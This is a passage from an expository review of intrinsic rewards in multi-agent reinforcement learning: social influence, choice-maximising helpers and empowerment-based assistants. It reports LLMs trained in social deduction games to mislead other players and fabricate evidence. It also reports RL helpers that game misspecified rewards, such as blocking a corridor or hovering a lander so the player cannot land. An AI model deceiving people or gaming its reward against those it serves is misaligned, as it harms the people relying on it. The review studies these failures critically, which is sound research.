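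An agent can't earn influence reward by always doing the same thing. Suppose k moves nine times in ten. The average probability of j going right rises to 0.83, so moving now earns only 0.02 nats and staying earns 0.95, for an average of 0.11. If k always moves, it earns nothing, even though j would react strongly if k ever stopped. The reward therefore favours varied behaviour and is largest for unusual actions that others respond to, so agents are likely to learn to signal.

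In training, Jaques and colleagues reward k with the divergence for the action it took instead of the average over all its actions, because this helps k learn which actions were influential. They also tried other measures and report that the choice of measure made little difference. One was pointwise mutual information, which covers only the action j took. In the first example, where k moves half the time, the pointwise mutual information is 0.49 nats if k moves and j goes right, and −1.50 nats if k moves and j goes left.

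The influence reward is closely related to empowerment, but it rewards an agent for controlling another agent's next action instead of its own future state.

### Movements that came to signal where the apples were

The three main experiments used Cleanup and Harvest with five agents, trained with A3C as in the 2018 work on inequity aversion. For each method, the researchers searched at random over settings and reported the best one, with five random seeds. They compared influence-rewarded agents with plain A3C agents and with agents that had the same inputs and networks but no influence reward. The influence reward led to higher collective return in all three experiments, although the results leave out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. The experiments differ in how much they assume:

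| Experiment | What k uses to influence j | Source of j's probabilities | Who can influence whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic influence | an action, in the same step | j's policy network | chosen influencers influence the rest |
| Messages | a message, one step earlier | j's policy network | every agent influences every other |
| Model of other agents | an action, one step earlier | k's own predictions | every agent influences those it can see |

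In the basic experiment, k reads j's probabilities directly from j's policy network, so the agents must train together. Influence also runs in only one direction. The influencers act first in each step, and the others see those actions before choosing their own. If k and j could both respond to each other within a step, their actions would have a circular dependence.

Agents without the influence reward did somewhat better when they could see what the others had just done. Adding the reward raised collective return further, and in Harvest the agents hardly learned without it. The best setting had one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest, so, as with inequity aversion, the designer had to choose the make-up of the group for each game.

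In the best Cleanup setting, the influenced agents also received the influence reward, a detail that appears only in the paper's list of settings. These agents gained by responding to the influencer, so some of the improvement may have come from rewarding them for attending to the influencer. The best Harvest setting did not include this extra reward.

Jaques and colleagues examined high-scoring runs to see how the influencers behaved. In one Cleanup run, the four ordinary agents wandered while waiting for apples, but the influencer stood still and moved only to fetch an apple. At one point it set off towards an apple that another agent couldn't see. Its movement therefore signalled to the other agent that there was an apple in that direction, and that agent changed its plans. At another point the influencer did not move towards the orchard, which signalled to an agent at the river that no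 apples had grown yet. The researchers compare this to the waggle dance bees use to tell each other where food is.

By this description, the influencer did little or no cleaning. It contributed information that helped the others time their trips between the river and the orchard. This is a more limited kind of cooperation than the guilty agents showed in the same game, where two of them regularly cleaned.

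### A channel for messages

In the second experiment, every agent could send messages. At each step, an agent chose one symbol from a small set (nine symbols in the best Cleanup setting and seven in the best Harvest setting), and all the others received it at the next step. The symbols had no meaning at first. Each agent had one policy for acting, which learned only from extrinsic reward, and another for sending messages, which could also learn from the influence reward. Influence now meant the effect of k's last message on j's action. Because messages sent at one step affected actions at the next, all the agents could influence each other and no longer had to be divided into fixed groups of influencers and others.

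When agents learned to send messages from extrinsic reward alone, there was almost no coordination between the symbols they sent and what the listeners did. Earlier work had also found that self-interested agents rarely learn to use a free communication channel. With the influence reward, agents learned faster and earned more reward for most of training. They also used symbols more consistently, with each symbol tending to accompany a particular action by the sender.

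In Cleanup, the best setting for the message policy was α = 0, so agents learned which messages to send without any extrinsic reward. In Harvest, the best α was 1. In both games, the policy for acting always learned from extrinsic reward, which agents got by eating apples.

Influence was rare, with fewer than 10% of steps having more influence than the average step. Symbols and responses were closely linked only in those steps. Jaques and colleagues take this to mean that listeners ignore most messages and respond only when a message is relevant to them.

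### Predicting the others instead of reading their policies

The third experiment removes the need to train agents together. Each agent has a model of other agents, a network that uses the others' previous actions and the agent's own view of the game to predict what they will do next. The model learns by comparing its predictions with what the others actually do. To calculate its influence reward, the agent feeds in actions it might have taken and sees how the predictions change. It needs to observe the others' actions but doesn't need access to their policies or rewards.

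Such a model could attribute j's move to k's when both moves have the same cause. For example, k and j might both go right because they see an apple appear there. To guard against this, the prediction also uses k's view and memory, which k based its own choice on. This accounts for the apple, so k's move counts as influence only if it makes a further difference to what j does.

The model can still be wrong, especially about agents that k can't see. The researchers therefore rewarded influence only on agents in view, and admit that this may encourage agents to stay close together. They defend this side effect by arguing that people also like company. But staying close is not always friendly. In related work they cite, a video game opponent rewarded for having control over the player's future state mostly learned to stay near the player.

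Modelling the other agents helped even without an influence reward, presumably because a network learns useful things about the game by predicting what others will do. Adding the reward raised collective return further in both games. The same reward formula worked in both, but the best weight on influence was 0.62 in Cleanup and 2.52 in Harvest.

### Does an influential message have to be useful?

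Jaques and colleagues concede that an agent may be able to influence another "in a non-cooperative way". For influence through actions, they respond with experimental results. Cooperation increased in two games where it is hard to achieve, and in a small separate test an influence-rewarded agent usually freed a trapped one. They argue that the problem doesn't arise for messages, because a listener can ignore them and its policy for acting learns only from extrinsic reward. It should therefore learn to respond only to messages that help it earn more of that reward.

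To test this, they took 100 combinations of settings and random seeds and compared how much each agent was influenced with how much reward it received. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because some settings make agents learn better. Agents that learn well are likely both to get more reward and to respond to messages, even if the messages contribute little to that reward. The Harvest correlation also accounts for only about 12% of the variation in reward.

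The argument also depends on repeated interaction, as the researchers point out. A speaker that lies loses its influence once listeners learn to ignore it, but this doesn't deter a speaker that meets each listener only once. Even in repeated play, a speaker can keep its influence if its messages help the listener on average. If eight messages in ten are true, the listener may do best to follow them all, and the speaker can use the other two to send it away from an apple. The Harvest agents had a reason to do this, but the Cleanup agents did not, because their message policy earned nothing from apples. A message can also help the listener but harm the group, for instance by revealing where the last apples in a patch are.

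The argument of Jaques and colleagues rules out influence against a listener's own interests only if the listener learns. In later work with language models, listeners that couldn't learn were influenced against their interests. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models to play games in which some players have secret roles. In one game, the trained model played an ally of the hidden werewolf and earned reward for getting other players to vote for an innocent player of its choice. The other players were fixed during this training, so they never learned to distrust it. With the most successful of five models, the chosen victim's share of votes rose by 28.7% and the werewolf side's win rate rose by 48%. With the least successful, the victim's share of votes rose by 2.1%.

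The same work suggests that well-meant influence can also do damage. Zhang and colleagues asked untrained models on the innocent side to plan how they would influence the others. This reduced Qwen3-4B's win rate from 21% to 12%, but it won 34% of games when they also asked it to track who was likely to be a werewolf. Planning influence on its own helped the other four models, so the harm isn't general. Zhang and colleagues plausibly explain the harm by suggesting that a persuasive player with the wrong suspect leads everyone to the wrong vote.

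One can instead reward a speaker only for moving listeners towards the truth. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) did this in a version of Among Us, a game in which crewmates try to identify an imposter who is killing them. Every living crewmate is polled before and after each message on whom it would vote for. The speaker's reward is the change in the total probability that the crewmates give to the real imposter. If three crewmates together give it 0.9 before a message and 1.5 after, the speaker earns 0.6. Unlike the influence reward of 2019, this reward is negative if the message misleads.

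Crewmates trained with this reward, and also trained to identify the imposter from what they saw and heard, won twice as often as crewmates trained only to win. Most of the gain came from training them to identify the imposter, and the reward for speaking added relatively little. The crewmates also sometimes made up evidence to get the real imposter voted out. These false messages influenced the listeners and helped them, so a message that benefits its listeners isn't necessarily honest.

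Sarkar and colleagues also trained imposters, reversing the reward so that they gained by misleading others. The imposters learned to imitate the way crewmates accuse each other, and crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them. Listeners that follow messages because they usually help are vulnerable to this kind of deception. The effect was limited here, since the crewmates still won between 51% and 56% of games after several rounds of training on both sides.

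### Paying only for influence that helps

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the influence reward is the same whether or not the influence benefits anyone. Several later methods try to correct this by including some measure of value.

*PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) multiplies k's influence on j by the reward that j then gets. In the example with the doorway and the fining beam, suppose j gains a point by going right to the orchard and loses a point by fleeing. Then k earns about 0.29 for moving if j goes to the orchard, and about −0.29 if j flees. The drawback is that k has to know j's reward, which the original method was designed to avoid.

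They tested this in a social dilemma with four agents, each with its own production line. An agent could consume an item for one point or "explore", which earned nothing at the time but eventually raised everyone's production. Exploring was certain to succeed only if at least two agents did it together. Agents influenced each other through messages and also had a curiosity reward. Those with the value-weighted influence reward had the highest total return, followed by agents with the original influence reward and then agents with curiosity alone. Plain agents failed to learn.

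But the agents with the original reward explored the most, even though they were not rewarded for what the others earned. In the value-weighted group, two of the four agents did most of the exploring and the other two mostly consumed. Kölle and colleagues describe this as specialisation, but it could also be free riding. The ranking is tentative because it comes from three random seeds and one small game. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from being able to send messages, because the comparison doesn't include agents that could send messages but had no influence reward.

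Another way to include value is to measure how much k's action changes j's expected future reward. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (2019) proposed this measure of influence and a purely informational one. The value-based measure credits k only with the change k caused, whereas adding j's expected reward to k's own would also credit k for what j achieved by itself.

Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, compared these measures with the reward of Jaques and colleagues and with a method of their own. They used two tasks in which a pair of agents rarely gets any reward. In Push-Box, both agents must push a heavy box in the same direction at the same time. In Secret Room, one agent has to hold a door open by standing on a switch so that the other can get through, and both must end up in the same room. These are averages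 over ten runs:

| Method | Push-Box, team performance | Secret Room, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fayad and Ibrahim's method | 146.66 | 0.68 |
| Value-based influence (2019) | 135.84 | 0.34 |
| Jaques and colleagues' influence reward | 86.67 | 0.25 |
| Informational influence (2019) | 75.09 | 0.46 |

Including value helped a lot in Push-Box, but in Secret Room the informational measure did better than the value-based one, so the evidence is mixed on whether value always improves an influence reward.

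The top row is hard to interpret. Fayad and Ibrahim reward an agent for reducing the gap between its teammates' value estimates and the targets those estimates are trained towards, and they treat a small gap as a sign that the teammates are doing well. But a teammate that reliably earns nothing also has a small gap, because its value estimate is accurate. Their method also rewards the team for trying unfamiliar combinations of actions, which probably matters a lot in tasks where reward is this rare.

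### How much harm does unfiltered influence do?

In *MAGIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from rewarding influence whether or not it helps. Their motivating example is a team of predators chasing prey. One predator can step aside so that a teammate reaches a better position a few moves later, or it can get in the teammate's way and spoil the capture. Both actions have a large effect on the teammate.

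In their method, a learned simulator predicts the next few steps, first with the action an agent took and then with alternatives. The influence score is the average difference between the teammates' predicted states, such as their positions or health, under the actual action and under the alternatives. The method then multiplies the score by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher if the team's situation has just improved by more than expected. Harmful influence therefore receives little reward but isn't penalised.

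Removing the gate reduced the predators' return from 57.6 to 47.3. On three combat maps based on the game StarCraft, the average win rate was 88.8% with the gate, 84.4% without it and 75.6% for a plain learner with no influence reward. On these maps, rewarding influence without the gate was still better than not rewarding it, which supports the reply of Jaques and colleagues that influence tends to help in practice, at least among teammates who all receive the same reward.

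Poor estimates of influence hurt performance more than the missing gate did. Looking three steps ahead worked best on the combat maps. At eight steps, the simulator's errors had grown so large that the win rate fell to 74.7%, and at ten steps it was 68.2%, well below the plain learner's. Any agent that has to predict its own influence could have the same problem, including the agents in the 2019 paper that modelled the others, although those looked only one step ahead.

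One weakness of the gate is that it depends on how the whole team does, so an agent that gets in a teammate's way can still earn a reward if someone else does something useful at the same moment. *CARGO* (2026), on cooperative driving, is more precise. It multiplies an agent's influence on another's next action by how much better that action was for the team than what the other agent would do on average. A driver that pushes another into a bad manoeuvre therefore loses reward, even if the rest of the traffic is flowing well.

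The other weakness, which *CARGO* shares, is that the method requires a measure of what is good for the team. In Cleanup or Harvest, each agent has only its own reward, so a designer would have to add up everyone's rewards to use either method. The influence reward would then lose its main advantage over inequity aversion.

### Influencing the environment, and being influenced

Two recent methods apply the idea of influence to the environment instead of to other agents' choices. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) directs all the agents' influence towards the same key parts of the environment, so that their efforts add up. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the effect of an agent's action with the effect its policy would have on average, and gives some features of the environment more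 weight than others. In Cleanup, a method of this kind could reward an agent for changing how dirty the river is. But someone or something would first have to pick out the river as important, which comes close to specifying the task.

*Wanting to be Understood* (2025) rewards each agent both when its actions affect what the other observes and when its own actions depend on what it has observed of the other. The paper contrasts these agents with the earlier ones, which it says had no motive to be influenced, but in the best Cleanup setting of the 2019 basic experiment, the influenced agents also received the influence reward. Rewarding agents for being influenced makes signals easier to establish, but it also undermines the argument that messages must be useful, because an agent can then earn reward by acting on a message that doesn't otherwise help it.

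All of these rewards leave open whether influence is good for the influenced agent. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) counts the ability to change others' behaviour as an advantage, because an agent that only behaves well cannot restrain one that exploits it, which was the problem with guilty agents. But the influence reward doesn't specify which behaviour to restrain, so an agent can earn as much by distracting a cleaner as by stopping a free rider.

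## Helpers that maximise another agent's choices: the 2022 experiments

A choice-maximising helper earns reward only for how much choice another agent, the leader, has, whereas an agent can earn influence reward by narrowing what another agent can do. Franzmeyer and colleagues presented the choice-maximising method in 2022 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They start from the problem that a helper often doesn't know what others want. People find it hard to state their goals fully, and the goals they do state may be ambiguous or contradict each other. But some kinds of help, such as opening a door or keeping attackers away, are useful to someone with almost any goal.

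At each step the helper receives C(s), an estimate of how much choice the leader has in the current state s. The helper learns to maximise the discounted sum

C(s₀) + γ · C(s₁) + γ² · C(s₂) + …

where γ is the discount factor. Everything therefore depends on how C measures choice.

### Three measures of choice

All three measures start from the leader's policy. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume the leader takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. The usual model of this is a Boltzmann policy, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its estimated value. Let Sₜ₊ₙ be the state after n more steps, where n is the horizon. This state is uncertain because the leader's actions are partly random.

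**Discrete choice** is the number of different states that the leader has any chance of being in after n steps:

DCₙ(sₜ) = number of states s with P(Sₜ₊ₙ = s | sₜ) > 0

On an open grid where the leader can stay still or move in four directions, it can reach 5 positions after one step and 25 after three. In a corridor one cell wide, it can reach 3 after one step and 7 after three. The count is easy to interpret but impractical in large or continuous environments. It also gives a position that the leader almost never reaches the same weight as one it reaches half the time.

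**Entropic choice** takes these probabilities into account by using the entropy of the future state:

ECₙ(sₜ) = H(Sₜ₊ₙ | sₜ) = −Σ P(Sₜ₊ₙ = s | sₜ) · log P(Sₜ₊ₙ = s | sₜ)

Suppose the leader could end up in four places, one with probability 0.97 and the others with probability 0.01 each. Its discrete choice is 4, but its entropic choice is only 0.24 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four places were equally likely. Entropic choice is a lower bound on the logarithm of discrete choice, because entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible states. A program can estimate entropic choice by simulating the leader many times and recording where it ends up. Entropic choice also rises if the environment moves the leader at random, whereas empowerment measures only the variety that the leader's own actions can control.

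**Immediate choice** is a shortcut. It sets the horizon to one step and assumes that each action leads to a different state. The probabilities of the next states are then the same as the probabilities of the actions, so the measure is just the entropy of the leader's policy:

IC(sₜ) = H(π(a | sₜ))

Immediate choice can be calculated without simulation, but it assumes that each action has a different result. That assumption fails if, for example, moving into a wall leaves the leader where it was. A leader in a corridor that picks its five actions at random has an immediate choice of 2.32 bits, the same as in the open. But three of those actions leave it in the same cell, so the entropy of its next position is only 1.37 bits. Walls therefore don't affect immediate choice unless they change how the leader behaves.

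### Leaving out the helper's own movements

In a two-player game, the state includes both agents' positions. A helper that maximised the entropy of the whole state could earn reward just by moving unpredictably.

A helper rewarded for the total entropy of the state can get a higher reward by wandering than by helping the leader. Suppose the leader is trapped behind a door. If the helper wanders and is equally likely to end up in any of four cells, the entropy is 2 bits, all due to the helper. If the helper instead stands on the switch that opens the door, the leader is equally likely to end up on either side, and the entropy is 1 bit, all due to the leader.

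Franzmeyer and colleagues correct this by conditioning the estimate on the helper's own actions over the same n steps, written A:

ECₙ(sₜ) = H(Sₜ₊ₙ | A, sₜ) = H(Sₜ₊ₙ, A | sₜ) − H(A | sₜ)

The right-hand side subtracts the uncertainty due to the helper's actions from the joint uncertainty about states and actions. In the example, wandering is now worth 2 − 2 = 0 bits and standing on the switch is worth 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Immediate choice doesn't need this correction because it uses only the leader's action probabilities.

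### Why more choice should help, and when it might not

Choice is useful as a reward only if leaders with more of it tend to do better. To argue that they do, Franzmeyer and colleagues appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals benefit from many of the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources or keeping options open. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner and co-authors formalised this idea and proved that, under certain conditions, optimal agents prefer to keep their options open for most reward functions.

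A leader is at a fork where the left path leads to room A and the right path to rooms B and C, and it can't turn back. If its apple is equally likely to be in any of the three rooms, going right is best two times in three. "Most" has a similar meaning in the theorem. If you rearrange which states any goal values, at least as many of the resulting goals favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

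The result requires a symmetry in the environment, where the futures available on one side include a rearranged copy of those available on the other. Here, the two rooms on the right include a match for the single room on the left. Without such a match, we can't tell which path is better from the number of states each can reach.

Even an agent that generally prefers more options may have reason to choose a state with fewer. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* defines a state's power, roughly, as the best result an agent could achieve from it, averaged over possible reward functions. In one of its examples, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east to one with a power of 2/3, yet north-east is optimal with probability 2/3 and north with probability only 1/3. Turner includes the same counterexample in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

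A simple case gives the same numbers. Suppose three places have values drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent can still reach all three after going north, but only two after going north-east. The best of three such values averages 3/4, and the best of two averages 2/3. If going north is a longer way to the two places that both routes can reach, it is worthwhile only when the third place is the best, which happens one time in three. A helper that steered the agent north to give it more options would therefore send it on a needless detour two times in three.

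The more serious limit is that a helper usually has one leader with one goal, and a theorem about most goals does not guarantee that the helper will help that leader. If the apple at the fork is in room A, a helper that opens the way to B and C but closes the way to A doubles the number of rooms the leader can reach while preventing it from getting the apple.

If the helper opens a door without removing any of the leader's options, a leader that always chooses well can't end up worse off, because it can still do everything it could do before. Showing this doesn't require the theorem. The theorem matters when the helper has to remove some of the leader's options to create others.

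But the leaders in this work don't always choose well, and extra options can make them choose worse. For example, a Boltzmann leader with one action worth 3 points and two worth nothing picks the good action with probability 0.91. If a helper adds two more worthless actions, that probability falls to 0.83, although the leader now has more choice by all three measures.

### A door and a dead end

Franzmeyer and colleagues first tested the helper on two small grids, using horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. One was the switch-and-door grid described earlier. In the other, the dead-end grid, the leader's goal is at the end of a narrow corridor, and the helper can help by staying out of the way.

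With a long enough horizon, the helper held the door open in one grid and left the corridor clear in the other. But a helper with a short horizon blocked the corridor and kept the leader away from its goal. Blocking the corridor was a good way to maximise the reward it had been given, so this was not a failure to learn. The leader has five options for its next step in the open, but only three in the corridor (forwards, backwards or staying still). A helper that looks one step ahead therefore loses reward whenever the leader enters the corridor, and can prevent that by standing in the entrance.

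To see why a longer horizon changes the result, imagine a room of 5 by 5 cells with a corridor of 4 cells leading off the middle of one side. All the numbers here are for discrete choice:

| Horizon | Leader at the end of the corridor, path clear | Leader in the middle of the room, helper blocking the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2 | 5 |
| 3 steps | 4 | 21 |
| 12 steps | 28 | 25 |

When the path is clear, the leader can reach 28 of the 29 cells within 12 steps from wherever it stands, because the helper occupies the other one. Being in the corridor therefore no longer reduces the leader's options, and blocking the corridor now only removes them. At 3 steps, however, the helper in this example would still do better by blocking.

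The horizon therefore has to be long relative to the distances in the environment, and the designer needs to know roughly how far away the important options are. Long horizons also require more computation. With five actions per step, there are 125 possible sequences of actions over 3 steps and about 244 million over 12. On a small grid, a program can avoid listing them all by tracking the probability of each cell, but this doesn't work in a large or continuous environment.

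### Gathering food and avoiding capture

Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice for the two larger games, so the helper again looked only one step ahead. This short horizon did less harm in both games than it had in the dead end.

Level-based foraging is a standard test of teamwork on a grid. In the version used in the 2022 experiments, two agents had to stand next to the same piece of food to collect it, so a leader with an unhelpful partner got nothing. The experiments compared the choice-maximising helper with a supervised helper, which received reward for the food itself. Over five random seeds, the leader did nearly as well with the choice-maximising helper as with the supervised one.

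Rewarding the helper for the entropy of the leader's policy makes it collect food, possibly because a leader waiting beside a piece of food has one clearly best action, which is to stay there. The leader's policy then has low entropy, and the helper can raise it by coming over and helping to collect the food, which frees the leader to go elsewhere. If so, the method depends on the leader having learned to wait for a partner.

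In the tag game, three adversaries chase the leader, and three helpers can protect it by getting in their way. The adversaries are faster than the leader and can easily catch it if nobody intervenes. The leader was caught less often with choice-maximising helpers than with supervised ones, even when the supervised helpers were also rewarded for staying close to it.

The advantage of rewarding choice in tag must come from learning, since a reward for choice can hardly describe the goal of avoiding capture better than a reward for avoiding capture does. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that captures are a sparse and noisy signal, because an adversary may fail to catch the leader through its own mistakes, whereas the leader's immediate choice gives the helpers a signal at every step. The tag result is therefore evidence that choice can be easier to learn from than task reward, but not that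 choice is a better goal. A supervised helper with a more informative reward might do as well.

### Sharing out resources

In the remaining test, the helper distributed three types of resource between two consumers. Each consumer would use only two of the types, and the helper wasn't told which. Because the test didn't involve movement, it is a useful check that choice means more than room to move.

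A helper that distributed the resources at random had a failure rate of 0.336, about what one would expect if each consumer has no use for one in three resource types. The supervised helper had a failure rate of 0.081, and helpers using the various measures of choice had rates between 0.071 and 0.082.

The small differences between the trained helpers probably mean little. Under the rules, even a helper that knows what each consumer wants fails about one time in twelve (0.083). All the trained helpers did about as well as possible, and chance can explain the failure rates slightly below that limit. The test shows that maximising choice was enough to solve the problem, but the problem was too easy to show whether one measure of choice is better than another.

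The helpers could solve the task because the measures depend on what the consumers actually do. If a consumer never uses a resource, having it adds nothing to the variety of that consumer's future states. A measure that counted everything a consumer could do with a resource would not distinguish wanted resources from unwanted ones. So in this task the helpers picked up the consumers' preferences indirectly, through their behaviour.

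### What the helper gets from the leader's policy

The helpers in foraging and tag depended on the leader's preferences even more directly. Their reward was the entropy of the leader's policy, which the researchers computed from the policy itself rather than from the leader's observed actions. The basic influence experiment of Jaques and colleagues needed the same kind of access. Researchers have this access in a simulation, but nobody can read a person's action probabilities, so a robot helping a person would have to estimate them with its own model. None of the four tests shows how well a helper would do with an imperfect model of a person.

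The leader had learned its policy from ordinary task reward, so the policy reflected the leader's goal. In tag, the leader had learned to flee. When an adversary closes in, only a few directions are good, and the leader's policy has low entropy. When the helpers keep the adversaries away, most directions are equally safe and the entropy rises. The helpers were never rewarded for preventing captures, but their reward tended to rise when the leader was safe, because the leader had been trained to avoid them. The system as a whole therefore depended on task reward.

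Immediate choice works in tag because an indifferent leader is usually a safe one. In other tasks, a leader may be indifferent because its options are all equally bad. If all five of a Boltzmann leader's actions are worthless, its immediate choice is at the maximum of 2.32 bits. If one action is worth 3 points more than the others, the leader takes it with probability 0.83 and its immediate choice falls to 0.98 bits. A helper can therefore lose reward by bringing the leader within sight of its apple, because the leader then strongly prefers one action, and could earn more by shutting the leader in an empty room.

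Entropic choice has a milder form of the same problem, since a leader that walks straight to its goal has a predictable future. Discrete choice avoids it as long as the leader has some chance of taking every action, because the count then depends only on where the leader could go. The measure that is easiest to compute is thus also the one whose high scores are most likely to reflect a lack of preference rather than many options.

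In most of the experiments, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the leader first and then froze its policy while the helper learned. The helper therefore avoided a difficulty that independent learners face in Cleanup and Harvest, where the other agents' behaviour keeps changing. Freezing the leader's policy also hides a possible side effect of immediate choice. An untrained leader acts almost at random, so its policy entropy starts high and falls as it learns. A helper trained alongside the leader could gain reward by slowing the leader's learning.

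Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained both agents at the same time on the grids and found the same outcomes as with frozen leaders. This makes it less likely that their grid results depend on freezing the leader. The check doesn't cover foraging or tag, where the leader has much more to learn and the helper's reward comes directly from the leader's policy.

None of the four tests was a social dilemma, because the helper had no task reward of its own to give up. The consumers and leaders never had to decide whether to help it in return. An agent in Harvest rewarded both for collecting apples and for giving its neighbours more choices would have to trade one against the other, and its behaviour would depend on the weight its designer gave to each, which Franzmeyer and colleagues did not have to set.

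## Helpers that raise a person's empowerment, from grid worlds to language models

Unlike entropic choice, empowerment counts only the variety in a leader's future that the leader controls. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed it as a goal for any agent that can sense and act, so that designers wouldn't have to invent a new one for each task. One of their examples is the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players realised that having more moves available is generally an advantage. But counting moves isn't enough, because several moves may have the same result. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat the environment as a communication channel. The agent puts in a sequence of actions, reads its sensors some steps later, and is empowered to the extent that the reading depends on the actions:

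Eₙ(s) = max I(A; Sₜ₊ₙ | s)

Here A is a sequence of n actions starting in state s, Sₜ₊ₙ is what the agent senses after the last of them, and I is the mutual information between the two. The maximum is over every way of choosing the sequence, and the agent has to choose the whole sequence in advance. Most later work on helpers uses the state of the environment instead of the sensor reading.

### Control compared with choice

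In a deterministic environment, the actions determine the final state, so the mutual information equals the entropy of that state, which is highest when the reachable states are equally likely. Empowerment is then the logarithm of discrete choice, the number of reachable states. The 5 cells within one step on an open grid give log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, the 25 within three steps give 4.64 bits, and the 3 within one step in a corridor give 1.58 bits. An agent walled into a single cell has 0 bits.

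Franzmeyer and colleagues show how this relates to their own measures. If the leader's actual policy replaces the maximum, the formula becomes entropic choice minus the uncertainty that remains when the leader's actions are known. In a deterministic environment, the two measures are therefore equal. They differ if the environment is noisy, and empowerment proper also differs from both if the leader has options that it doesn't use. Some one-step cases, in bits:

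| Situation | Entropic choice | Information under the leader's own policy | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two exits, and the leader takes each half the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two exits, and the leader always takes the left one | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two exits, each chosen half the time, but a quarter of attempts end at the wrong one | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| A wind carries the leader to one of four cells, whatever it does | 2 | 0 | 0 |

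A helper that maximised entropic choice would leave the leader in the wind, where the leader has no control. Maximising empowerment avoids this mistake. A leader who always takes the left exit also keeps full empowerment, because the right exit remains available.

The disadvantage is that a helper has to know what would happen if the leader took actions it never takes. Franzmeyer and colleagues object that this requires a list of the leader's possible actions and a simulator to try them in, so a helper can't learn another agent's empowerment just by watching. Empowerment also counts options that the leader will never want.

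### Companions and adversaries in games

Video games were an early use for helpers of this kind because a game already comes with its own simulator. Programmers usually give computer-controlled characters fixed rules or goals, which stop making sense when the game world changes. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016) wanted a companion that could support a player in many games (*Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*).

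The companion's objective combines the player's empowerment, the companion's own empowerment, and the effect of the companion's actions on the player. In an account by CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, Salge describes a companion in a dungeon game that tries to stay alive, help the player, and keep the player empowered. The companion needs no separate reward for survival, because a dead character can't affect anything and so has zero empowerment.

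According to *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018), this should work if players gain options and influence as they get closer to their goal, as they do when they collect resources or better weapons. The paper also reverses the sign of the player's empowerment in the character's reward, which turns a helper into an adversary that increases its own empowerment and reduces the player's.

The evidence for both kinds of character is mostly qualitative. The Game AI Research Group (2020) describes two observational studies of short scenes in a custom-made game. Such studies can show that the motive produces believable behaviour, but they don't measure how much a companion improves a player's results.

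### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), tested the idea against a rival method and with real people. Their helper's reward is

R = R₀ + c · E

where E is the person's empowerment, R₀ covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c is a weight.

In the first test, a simulated person heads straight for a goal on a grid but is surrounded by heavy blocks. The helper can move the blocks but can't see the goal. It estimates the person's empowerment by simulating 1,000 futures and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. The other helpers infer the goal from a list of candidates, adjusting the probability of each one after every move the person makes.

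The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials, and the average number of steps in the successful ones. A trial failed if it lasted 1,000 steps.

| Helper | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
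| Infers the goal, with every cell as a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.10 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

The goal-inferring helpers failed when they put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block without moving, so the helper learned nothing more and left the block there. A helper that maximises empowerment would move the block, because that gives the person another cell to enter. The comparison is somewhat unfair to inference, because a helper with a better model of the person could treat standing still beside a block as evidence that the goal is underneath.

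Calculating empowerment was too slow for training alongside real people, so Du and colleagues substituted the variance of the final states in a few random simulations. Variance is only a rough guide to control. If an agent can reach just the two ends of a line, at −5 and 5, the variance is 25 and its empowerment is 1 bit. If it can reach all eleven whole-number positions from −5 to 5, the variance falls to 10, but its empowerment rises to 3.46 bits. On the grid, a helper using the substitute still freed the person in at least 99% of trials, but the person took more steps.

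The test with people used *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program received the player's recent inputs but not the location of the landing site, and could override an input that it rated much worse than the best action. Two versions of the copilot received a reward for a successful landing, and one of them also received the empowerment bonus. The experiment therefore tested empowerment only as an addition to task reward, so it can't show whether empowerment helps without one.

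Twenty people played 50 rounds with each copilot. They landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the bonus and 17% without it. (The results table prints the first figure as −33, presumably by mistake.) The copilot with the bonus had learned to slow and steady the lander, although nobody had specified that stability was useful.

Players agreed more strongly that this copilot made parts of the task easier, with an average rating of 6.4 out of 7 against 5.55. They also rated their control higher, at 4.7 against 3.6, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Some of their comments suggest this was because the copilot kept the lander steady partly by taking over the side thrusters. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing. It was preserving the player's options at the expense of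 the goal, since a lander can go almost anywhere while it hovers but not after it has landed.

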